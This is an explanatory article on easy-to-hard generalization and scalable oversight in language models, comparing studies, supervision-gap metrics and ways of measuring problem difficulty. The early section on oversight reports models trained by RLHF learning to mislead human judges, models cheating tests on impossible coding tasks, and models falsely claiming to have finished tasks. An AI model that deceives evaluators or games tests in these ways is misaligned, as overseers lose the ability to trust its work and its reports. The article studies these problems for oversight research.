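# Easy-to-hard generalization: training AI on reliably labeled simple problems

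## Supervising hard tasks with easy labels

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems when it was trained with labels for only easy ones. A label is an answer, or a verdict on an answer, that a person supplies for the model to learn from. A problem is "easy" if people can label it reliably and "hard" if they cannot. The subject is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it matters more as language models take on work that their users cannot check.

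Suppose a laboratory wants a language model to answer physics questions correctly, from school exercises to open research questions. Its staff can label answers to thousands of the exercises with hardly a mistake, but they can't reliably label answers to the research questions, because no answer key exists. The laboratory could collect labels on the research questions anyway and accept that many will be wrong. Alternatively, it could train only on the exercises and rely on easy-to-hard generalization, in which the model carries the correct behavior over to the research questions.

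Labels become unreliable well before the research frontier. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point to specialized physics problems that have objective answers but that people who hold or are studying for a PhD get wrong as much as 40 percent of the time.

### The scalable oversight problem

The laboratory's difficulty is a case of scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training AI models. The limit there is largely time. Someone who could judge a piece of work in a few hours does not have those hours for every training example, so developers use quicker signals that track the real goal imperfectly.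 In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs, where extra hours help less.

Human errors on hard problems are often systematic. Random errors might be tolerable, since a model with enough data can average them out, but one grader after another accepts the same plausible wrong derivation, and a model trained on their labels can learn to produce it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) saw a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models agreed with the weak ones more often than the weak ones were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes.

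Human graders produce a similar effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. They gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on a question-answering task and by 18.3 percent on a programming task.

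Newer models still have this problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch most errors like these fairly easily, but the paper warns that training for human approval will remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to find.

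One response is to make the judges better, by giving them AI assistants or by splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits*, though, nobody has documented a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Easy-to-hard generalization is attractive because it doesn't require people to judge the hard tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people cannot evaluate performance on those tasks, they cannot directly measure whether the training carried over.

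### The three-way comparison

Researchers get around this by cheating a little. They take hard problems whose answers somebody does know, withhold those answers from training, and bring them back for the test. The experiment then compares three scores on the same hard problems:

- the zero-shot floor, from a model that simply receives the question, with no labeled examples at all;
- the score of the same model after training on easy labels;
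- the hard-label ceiling, from the same model after training on correctly labeled hard problems.

The comparison is fair only if the last two get equal amounts of training data. Hase and colleagues used 160 problems for each whenever they trained parameters, partly because the dataset with the fewest hard problems had only 603, and they needed most of those for testing. They acknowledge that the design is limited to "hard" problems that people have managed to label, which excludes unsolved scientific questions.

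"Training" covers several procedures. In-context learning puts a few solved examples into the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights (its learned parameters). Fine-tuning changes the weights, or a small set of added ones, so that the model assigns higher probability to the labeled answers. A third method freezes the model and fits a linear classifier to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Hase and colleagues extract a vector z for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, compute the score w·z using the classifier's learned weights w, and pick the answer with the highest score.

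The other two methods separate the generator, which produces solutions, from the evaluator, which scores them. A reward model is a trained evaluator. Outcome reward models judge a whole solution, and process reward models judge each step. Reinforcement learning has the generator attempt problems and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic check of the final answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automatic check needs an answer key, whereas a reward model can score solutions to unlabeled problems, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. The reward model's scores on those problems may be unreliable, however.

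### Two ratios and their floors

Hase and colleagues condense the three scores into one number, the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms measure performance on hard test problems. Suppose a model gets 50 percent right zero-shot, 58 percent after training on easy labels and 60 percent after training on hard ones. Training on easy labels adds eight points and training on hard labels adds ten, so SGR is 8/10, or 80 percent.

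If the zero-shot score is 59 percent and the ceiling stays at 60, an easy-trained score of 59.8 still gives 80 percent. But a score of 59 gives zero, 61 gives 200 percent and 58 gives minus 100 percent. On a test of 600 questions, one point is six questions, and the sampling error on a score near 60 percent is about four points either way at the 95 percent confidence level. Testing all three models on the same questions cancels some of that noise, but far from all of it. If the ceiling equals the zero-shot score, the ratio is undefined.

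This problem affects published figures. On hard grade-school science questions, with difficulty measured by grade level, Hase and colleagues estimate an SGR of 0.96 ± 0.10, which is precise enough to be informative. The estimate is 0.97 ± 0.59 for college science and mathematics questions, and 0.72 ± 0.93 for trivia questions that require combining several facts. That last interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65, so a reader who sees only "0.72" will think the result is more conclusive than it is. The three raw accuracies, with their errors, are more useful than the ratio.

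Studies of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on the fallible labels of a weaker one, use a similar-looking ratio called the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (Student − Weak teacher) / (Strong ceiling − Weak teacher)

The ceiling is again a strong model's score with correct labels, but the floor is the teacher's own score. This floor suits Burns and colleagues' question of whether a student can exceed its teacher, but it can greatly overstate how much the labels helped. For example, a teacher might score 40 percent, while the strong model scores 50 zero-shot and has a ceiling of 60. If the teacher's labels have no effect, the student stays at 50. PGR is then 10/20, or 50 percent, whereas recovery measured from the zero-shot floor is zero. Hase and colleagues chose the zero-shot floor for this reason, having found that a strong model without supervision can far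 outperform a weak model with it.

The zero-shot floor has its own weakness, because it depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-2-70b scored 4.8 percent with a bare instruction to think step by step and 56.2 percent after eight worked examples. Eight examples surely did not teach the model arithmetic, so much of the gain must come from showing it what a finished solution looks like, which is counted in SGR as an effect of supervision. Hase and colleagues tested whether format alone explains their results by writing prompts with trivial questions in the right format, such as "what color is a sunny sky?" They found that accuracy on hard problems still varied with the difficulty of the examples. But they ran that check only on the college questions and the trivia, not on GSM8K, where the floor looks most suspect.

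Sun and colleagues chose not to use either ratio. In their experiments, models trained only on easier problems sometimes beat models trained on all difficulty levels, so the latter's performance is a questionable "ceiling" to divide by.

### Elicitation or teaching

If a model trained on easy problems does well on hard ones, one explanation is elicitation, meaning that the model already had the knowledge and the labels got it to use it. A language model learns in pretraining to continue all kinds of text, including text by people who get physics wrong, so a few correctly answered questions may be enough to indicate that correct answers are wanted. Burns and colleagues base their optimism on this idea, since a supervisor who only has to draw out a skill doesn't need to have it. Hase and colleagues also favor this explanation and say they do not conclude that they are teaching models entirely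 new skills. It is hard to see how else ten school-level examples could help with college physics, since they don't contain the physics the model would be missing.

The other explanation is that the labels taught the model a procedure that also works on harder problems. A child who learns to carry digits in two-digit sums can add twenty-digit numbers without having seen one. The machine-learning equivalent is a model that trains on three-step plans and then solves problems that need five steps.

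These readings imply different results on problems that no pretraining text answers. If easy labels only elicit what a model already knows, the model will succeed where it has worked out the answer in some other way and fail elsewhere, however clean the labels. Working out answers this way is at least possible. Burns and colleagues took an image model that had never seen category labels and trained it on the fallible labels of AlexNet, an older and weaker vision network. The model became much more accurate than AlexNet. They still warn that their language results may be too optimistic, because pretraining text probably contained many of the test tasks in some form, and that knowledge absent from the text may be harder to elicit.

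If a model learns a procedure from easy labels, it can apply that procedure to problems without published answers, as long as the procedure fits. The laboratory could expect good answers to a longer calculation of a familiar type, but should expect little on a question that requires a new idea. A learned procedure can also transfer less widely than expected. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy instances helped on harder ones under every method tried except plain fine-tuning, but the benefit was almost zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

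Most experiments cannot distinguish the two, and memorization could also explain the results. Hase and colleagues could not verify that their test questions were missing from the models' pretraining data. If a model had memorized the hard answers, its SGR could be near 100 percent, but researchers would learn nothing from it about open questions. Hase and colleagues recommend private test sets or questions written after the model's training cutoff.

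### Origins

The earliest related work is on curriculum learning, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2009. It orders training examples from easy to hard so that a model learns the hard ones better, but the training set still includes the hard examples and their labels. A harder test is whether a model can solve hard problems when training leaves them out. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried a form of this test on recurrent networks, which apply the same computation repeatedly and so can run longer on a bigger problem.

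Early results with language models were discouraging. In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that BERT did worse at commonsense reasoning after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. In 2023, Fu and colleagues found that complex worked examples in a prompt outperformed simple ones. Later that year, Burns and colleagues used the name "easy-to-hard generalization" for a variant of the problem they were studying, in which the supervisor labels easy cases reliably and doesn't label hard ones. In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy labels did nearly as well as models trained on hard labels, and suggested that scalable oversight might be easier than people had thought. Sun and colleagues used the easy labels to train the evaluator instead of the generator.

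Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on one narrow band of difficulty and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighboring bands and shrank as the difficulty gap between training and test problems widened. In some cases, the trained model scored below its zero-shot score from before training. They suspect that earlier studies disagree partly because those studies relied on human judgments of difficulty, and the questions people find hard are often not the ones language models get wrong.

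## How problem difficulty is measured

Every experiment on easy-to-hard generalization depends on how the researchers sorted problems into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues list five ways a problem can be hard, and no single measure covers them all. A problem may need specialized training, take people a long time, leave them unsure of their answers, or divide experts who agree that a right answer exists. It may also have a known solution method that is expensive or unreliable, such as running an experiment.

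### Measures based on people

Grade level is the school year in which a student could typically answer the question. It often comes with the question, so collecting it takes no extra work. Hase and colleagues count science questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard, and in a separate set they count high-school questions as easy and college questions as hard. But grade level mostly reflects when schools teach a subject, so a third-grade question that requires careful reasoning may be harder than an eighth-grade question about a simple fact.

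An expert rating is a specialist's opinion of how hard the question is, on a scale such as 1 to 3. A specialist can notice a trap in the wording that the grade level doesn't reflect, but the rating usually comes from very few people. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averages the ratings of two experts. Replacing the experts with a language model doesn't seem to help. *Can Large Language Models Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models' difficulty ratings tend to agree with each other but differ systematically from what students struggle with.

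Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from educational psychology, ranks questions by the kind of thinking they require: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing or evaluating. The ranking doesn't depend on how obscure the knowledge is, so recalling the melting point of a rare compound belongs on the lowest level even though almost nobody can do it.

The MATH dataset grades its competition mathematics problems from 1 to 5, a coarse scale that tracks model performance to some extent. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared these levels with difficulty estimates from models' answers to 500 of the problems. The median estimate generally rose with the level, with exceptions in geometry and intermediate algebra, and the estimates varied more at higher levels.

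Human solving time is one of the five senses of hardness above, but Hase and colleagues had no measurements of it. It is a good guide to how much a label costs but a less reliable guide to whether the label is right. For example, a careful person will correctly multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, even though it takes a while, but people can answer a trick question wrongly in seconds.

### Measures based on the text

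Question length and answer length are the easiest measures to compute. They may track difficulty because a longer question can contain more premises and a longer answer may be more specific. But short questions can also be hard. Mathematicians have been trying for centuries to answer "Is every even number greater than two the sum of two primes?", which is twelve words long. On yes/no trivia, answer length would only separate the questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no", so Hase and colleagues didn't use it there.

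Counting the reasoning steps in a written solution is more informative. On GSM8K's word problems, Hase and colleagues define easy as two or three steps and hard as six to eleven. The count doesn't reflect how hard each step is, so a problem that takes eleven additions is rated harder than one that takes a single original idea. It also depends on how finely the writer divided the solution into steps.

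### Measures based on model performance

A model's pass rate on a question is the share of its attempts that are correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from 50 attempts for small models and five for a larger one. Five attempts allow only six possible values, so the resulting ranking of questions by difficulty is crude. A pass rate also applies only to one model with particular settings, and it can rise if the same model reasons for longer.

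Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Minimum description length (MDL) extends this by measuring how hard a question is for models trained on different amounts of data. To estimate it, Hase and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on between 5 and 900 examples and averaged their confidence in the correct answer. They used these small models as a stand-in for human labelers so that they could test a stronger model on questions that were hard for weaker ones. But MDL is only meaningful if the small models are reasonably good at the task. On GSM8K their loss was so high that Hase and colleagues left MDL out when they compared the measures.

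### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. A model with ability 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, on a question of difficulty −1. On a question of difficulty 2, its probability is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of which test takers got which questions right.

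Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes nothing. Researchers therefore can't compare scores from two benchmarks that they fitted separately. A science question with a difficulty of 2 may be much easier than a competition problem with a difficulty of 2.

Other versions add parameters. For multiple-choice questions, a guessing floor c changes the formula to c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))). With four options and c = 0.25, the 0.27 above becomes 0.45. A discrimination parameter sets how steeply success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that when this curve is flat, even some high-ability models fail the question, which may mean the question is ambiguous.

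Kordi and colleagues tried these versions but went back to the simple one. A four-parameter fit placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because it could account for the failures without rating the questions as difficult.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026; a different Sun and Yu from the 2024 paper) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that IRT is better than counting how many models fail each question, because difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. That is a good reason to use IRT when different models attempt different questions. But if every model answers every question, the Rasch model always ranks the questions by their number of failures, regardless of which models failed, and changes only the spacing between them. Consistent with this, *RIDE* (2025) found that failure rate and IRT difficulty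 had similar correlations with human ratings across 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions.

### Ratings from thousands of models and contestants

Kordi and colleagues took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with results for thousands of models on the same benchmarks. They fitted the Rasch model separately to six benchmarks, using results from between 4,354 and 5,870 LLMs for each. They sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal-sized bins.

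The order of difficulty barely changed when the researchers refitted the statistical model using results from a random quarter of the language models. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.998. (Rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Models from the newer Qwen3 family, which were not in the data, also did worse on the harder bins. A wrong answer key can also make a question look hard, so the researchers inspected samples from the hardest bins. They found five mislabeled questions in GSM8K's hardest bin, less than 4 percent of the bin.

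Bins with equal numbers of questions don't cover equal ranges of difficulty. According to Sun and colleagues' 2026 paper, questions cluster at certain difficulties on many benchmarks. On 10 of the 25 benchmarks they studied, the questions would have to move an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. A gap of three bins can therefore mean a much larger difference in difficulty on one benchmark than on another.

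In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) rated the difficulty of problems in six datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, using human performance for three of the datasets. For mathematics competitions, they started from the published percentage of students who solved each problem. Harder contests attract stronger students, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, and they fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to account for this. A problem about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds scores 0.134, while one about the greatest possible number of distinct integers in a 16-by-16 table scores 0.784.

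Easy2Hard-Bench rates the difficulty of programming problems and chess puzzles with Glicko-2, a rating system for competitive players, by treating each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. A problem's rating rises when a person fails to solve it, and rises more if that person is highly rated. Glicko-2 also tracks the uncertainty of each rating and allows for changes in players' ability over time.

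The ratings for the other three datasets come from language models on the leaderboard. To check them against human opinion, Ding and colleagues asked 50 people which of two problems was harder and took a majority of five votes for each pair. The ratings matched the majority on 94 percent of the GSM8K pairs, but on only 74 percent for ARC (grade-school science) and 73 percent for Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many participants said the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to rank. Kordi and colleagues report that Ding's group selected the language models whose rankings best matched human judgments, so that selection may explain some of the agreement.

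### How far the measures disagree

Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between their measures of difficulty, but the accuracy of their main model, Llama-2-70b, fell as difficulty rose on nearly every measure. Both can be true because average accuracy can fall from one level to the next while the individual questions within each level vary widely.

Kordi and colleagues compared IRT difficulty with the other measures and got results that ranged from moderate agreement to mild disagreement:

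| Benchmark | Measure | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

They conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. This is probably true, but the table is weak evidence for it. Length is a property of the text, and nobody asked people whether the longer questions were harder. The MATH figures also come only from Level 5 problems, and restricting data to one level tends to weaken correlations.

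Individual questions are more convincing evidence that grade level and measured difficulty don't always match. A third-grade question about a force pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth of ARC, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams is in the easiest tenth. Sometimes the reason for a mismatch is easy to guess. A high-school question in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro asks for the minimum sample size for an election poll. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a rounding mistake is enough to get the question wrong.

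Word puzzles let researchers compare models with actual human performance. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80 percent of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", which models missed 98.3 percent of the time. Conversely, *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Models still generally did better on the items that more people got right.

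The mismatch between human and model difficulty may grow as a model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the correlation between the two on the same competition problems fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as they raised the model's reasoning effort. But they estimated model difficulty with a linear classifier applied to the model's activations, and its predictions also became less accurate at higher effort, so some of the fall could be noise.

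### Choosing a measure

For oversight, the measure should reflect difficulty for humans, because the easy set has to contain questions that people label reliably. The easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro by IRT includes a college-level question about classifying an enzyme, which many labelers would get wrong. The ideal measure would be the labelers' own error rate under normal working conditions, but none of the measures above records it. Student success rates come closer than grade level, but they measure whether people can solve a problem, while a labeler may only have to check an answer.

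Whether the training transfers may depend on what is hard for the model. A split by grade level leaves many questions in the "hard" set that the model already answers correctly, and some in the "easy" set that it gets wrong. A model can do well on such a split and still transfer poorly between IRT bins, because the difficulty gap between grade levels may be large for people but small for the model.

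Researchers can use both kinds of measure by splitting the data by a human measure, reporting the model-based difficulty of each part, and giving separate results for the questions that are hard on both. Those results are less precise because they come from fewer questions. If a third of Hase and colleagues' 603 college-level questions were also hard for models, about 200 would remain, and the sampling error on a score near 50 percent would be about seven points either way.

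Model-based difficulty also goes out of date. If every model improves by the same amount, pass rates rise but Rasch difficulties stay the same, because the models' higher ability estimates account for the change. If models improve more on some kinds of question than on others, the order of difficulty changes too. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge this, but their refits with fewer models don't address it because those models came from the same leaderboard. The Qwen3 results do suggest that the order lasts for at least a while.

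Human ratings of difficulty may be more durable than ratings based on language models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear classifiers to predict difficulty from a model's activations at different stages of reinforcement learning. Predictions of human difficulty stayed accurate or improved, while predictions of difficulty for other language models became up to 50 percent worse in some layers. However, the two kinds of rating came from different datasets, so differences between the problems may explain part of the contrast.

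Several difficulty measures, like the tests themselves, work only on problems with known answers. Pass rate, loss and IRT need an answer key to score the models' attempts, and counting solution steps requires a solution. For an open research question, the remaining measures are mostly expert opinion, question length and estimated time to solve. A laboratory therefore can't place its unsolved problems on the IRT scale or tell whether they are slightly or much harder than the hardest benchmark questions.

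## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

The two main studies of easy-to-hard generalization in language models reached nearly opposite conclusions. Hase and colleagues found labels for easy problems almost as useful as labels for hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues found that training helps mainly on problems close in difficulty to the training data. The studies differed in how they measured difficulty, but also in the kinds of model they used, how they trained them, and what they calculated from the results.

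### High recovery on four benchmarks

Hase and colleagues used questions from four benchmarks. ARC contains grade-school science questions, GSM8K contains word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts. They also took high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They repeated parts of the work with smaller Llama-2 models, a chat version of Llama-2-70b, and two models from other developers.

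In the main experiments, the model saw ten solved examples in its prompt for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two benchmarks. The examples for StrategyQA and GSM8K included written-out reasoning. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random selections of examples, and their confidence intervals account for both the choice of examples and the limited number of test questions. These are the shares of the supervision gap that easy examples recovered on hard questions:

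| Benchmark | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC | Expert rating 1 | Expert rating 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC | Bloom levels 1 and 2 | Bloom levels 4 and 5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

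The paper's main result is that all six estimates lie between 70 and 100 percent. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079. At the usual 5 percent threshold, those two results are compatible with easy examples recovering nothing. The intervals are narrower when the test includes questions of every difficulty: 1.00 ± 0.27 for MMLU and 0.87 ± 0.32 for StrategyQA. There is therefore better evidence that easy examples work on a typical mixture of questions than that they work on the hard ones.

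The raw accuracies are easier to interpret than the ratio. On ARC, accuracy on hard questions varied by at most 0.2 points across easy, medium and hard examples. On GSM8K's hard problems, the model got 23.7 percent right with easy examples and 28.2 percent with hard ones. That 4.5-point difference would matter to someone who needed a model for long word problems, even though the ratio shows 79 percent recovery.

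That ratio also depends heavily on the model's very low zero-shot score on GSM8K. Suppose a better zero-shot prompt that taught the model only how to lay out a solution had raised its score on the hard problems to 20 percent. Easy examples would then have added 3.7 points and hard examples 8.2, and SGR would be 45 percent.

Earlier results conflict with these less than they seem to. In 2023, Fu and colleagues found that complex worked examples beat simple ones for GPT-3 models on StrategyQA and GSM8K, and Llama-2-70b's raw scores on the hard questions in both sets show the same pattern. Swayamdipta and colleagues got their negative result in 2020 with BERT, a much smaller model. Hase and colleagues think newer models do better because they learn far more in pretraining.

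The researchers also tried training parameters on 160 examples instead of prompting. With QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, recovery stayed between 70 and 100 percent on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA. Recovery was lower on GSM8K, but models trained on its easy problems did better on easy and medium questions than models trained on its hard problems, and so did as well across the whole benchmark.

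### Format and contamination

To control for format learning, the comparison also included trivial questions in the same layout. The best set of real examples beat the other real examples by a statistically significant margin in three of four cases. This shows that the content of the examples matters, but the layout could still account for much of the gain over zero-shot.

The control also fits poorly with the main result, because it relies on accuracy changing with the difficulty of the examples, while the main result is that accuracy hardly changes. In one of the control's settings, StrategyQA without written reasoning, hard examples gave Llama-2-70b no benefit at all, so there was no gain from hard labels that easy labels could recover.

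Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, and Qwen-72b appeared to have trained on StrategyQA questions with written-out reasoning. They found similar recovery in Llama-2-70b and Mixtral, which showed no signs of having seen the questions, but a model can memorize answers without detectable signs.

### Larger models and wider gaps

If easy labels became less useful as models improved, the method would fail when it was most needed. Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found recovery near 100 percent at every size. This is encouraging, but the interval for the largest model was ±59 percentage points, so a real decline from 100 to 60 percent could easily go unnoticed. They also tested every model on the same college questions, whereas in practice people give better models harder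 work.

The researchers then widened the difficulty gap by taking examples from much earlier school years while still testing on college questions. High-school examples had recovered 97 percent of the supervision gap, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent, and third-grade examples recovered 57 percent. It's remarkable that third-grade science questions help with college physics at all, but elicitation would produce this kind of result.

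The decline from 74 to 57 percent is small in absolute terms. Ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy on the full set of MMLU questions by 8.5 points. If the gain on college questions was about the same, the decline amounts to 17 percent of it, which is 1.4 points or roughly nine of the 603 questions. The drop from 97 to 74 percent is also harder to interpret because the high-school examples came from MMLU and the eighth-grade ones from ARC, so the examples became less similar to the test in style and subject as well as easier. Hase and colleagues conclude only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough.

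They also concluded that a developer may do better training on easy data when hard data costs more or has more labeling errors. But that depends on how much easier the data is than the task, and two or three levels of difficulty are too few to show how large that gap can get before the benefit disappears.

### Training on one band of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version of their study in March 2026, trained models on one of their ten IRT difficulty bins at a time. The bins are numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). The six benchmarks were ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which consists of questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

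They used seven instruction-tuned models, which developers had already trained to answer questions and follow requests. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three were Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of the ten bins and tested that copy on the other nine. Across the six benchmarks, this produced 420 fine-tuned models.

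Each score is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a test bin minus the original model's zero-shot accuracy on that bin. The scores form a ten-by-ten grid for each model and benchmark, with a row for each training bin and a column for each test bin. A positive score means that fine-tuning helped. The diagonal cells are blank because the training and test questions would be the same.

The largest gains were close to the diagonal, where the training and test questions were similar in difficulty. The details varied by benchmark:

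- On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on neighboring easy bins after training on bin 0, but its performance dropped off quickly from bin 5 upward.
- On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions.
- On ARC, there was almost no gain on any bin, whichever bin the model trained on.
- On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between levels, but the Llama models showed none for most bins.

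As the gap widened, accuracy eventually fell below the zero-shot score, both for models trained on easy questions and for those trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern in all seven models and expect it to hold in larger ones. Their expectation is an extrapolation, since Llama-2-70b has five times as many parameters as their largest model.

Individual cells in the grids are noisy, so a gradual decline across many bins is better evidence than any one cell. Dividing a benchmark into ten bins leaves about 1,200 questions per bin for MMLU-Pro but only about 130 for GSM8K and 76 for MuSR. For a score near 50 percent, the sampling error is about three points either way with 1,200 questions and eleven with 76. The researchers left two other benchmarks out of their main results because each bin had fewer than 55 questions and the models didn't seem to learn from them.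 Agreement among the seven models is weaker evidence than it would be if each had answered different questions, because they all share the same sampling error.

Some of the losses may also come from fine-tuning itself. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the answers and solutions in MATH, every model performed significantly worse than it had zero-shot. They fixed this by replacing the solutions with correct ones generated by Qwen and Llama models. Instruction-tuned models already have a way of working through problems, and training them to imitate terse textbook solutions seems to disrupt it.

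The researchers describe this fix only for MATH, so similar damage may have lowered scores on other benchmarks. Such damage could also explain why the losses grow with the difficulty gap, because a model that has learned to write short solutions to easy problems may write solutions that are too short for hard ones. That would be a failure to generalize, but not the same as lacking the skill to solve the problem.

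### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is that Hase and colleagues divide the gain from easy labels by the gain from hard labels, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain from the labels they used. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on hard questions zero-shot, 41 percent after training on easy questions and 41.2 percent after training on hard ones. The SGR is 83 percent (1/1.2), which makes easy labels look excellent, while the raw gain of one point makes them look almost useless, and both descriptions are correct.

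SGR can look good even when training makes the model worse. If a model scores 40 percent before training, 38 percent after training on easy questions, and 37 percent after training on hard ones instead, SGR is (−2)/(−3), or 67 percent. The grid would show the training on easy questions as a loss of two points.

Instruction-tuned models also have less to gain. Ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy on ARC from 85.9 to 91.8 percent, probably in large part by getting a base model to answer the question instead of continuing the text. Instruction-tuned models usually do this already, so if easy labels work by elicitation, they should help these models little. Their near-zero gains on ARC fit this explanation but don't show that hard labels would have done better.

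It is hard to tell from the grids whether they would have, because the blank diagonal leaves no hard-label ceiling. To find the ceiling for bin 9, the researchers would have needed to train on some of its questions and test on the rest. Without that score, nobody can calculate SGR from their results.

A neighboring bin can serve as a rough substitute for the missing ceiling, however. A model trained on bin 8 has had nearly the right supervision for bin 9. If it improves on bin 9 and a model trained on bin 0 doesn't, the easy labels recovered little of the available gain. Gains were concentrated where training and test difficulty were close, which suggests that this happened on some benchmarks. The missing ceiling is therefore a serious problem for interpreting the results on ARC, where nothing helped much, but a less serious one for MMLU-Pro, where training helped on nearby difficulty levels.

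Hase and colleagues also split the questions by their loss-based measure of difficulty, and recovery remained high. The mismatch between human and model difficulty therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, though Kordi and colleagues attribute much of it to that mismatch.

The training results from Easy2Hard-Bench support the same conclusion. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned models on problems with continuous difficulty ratings, including ratings chosen to agree with human judgments. According to Kordi and colleagues, the models generalized best to problems of similar difficulty, and they generalized less well as the training problems became harder. If human-aligned ratings also produce this local pattern, the choice between human and model-based difficulty probably matters less than the other differences.

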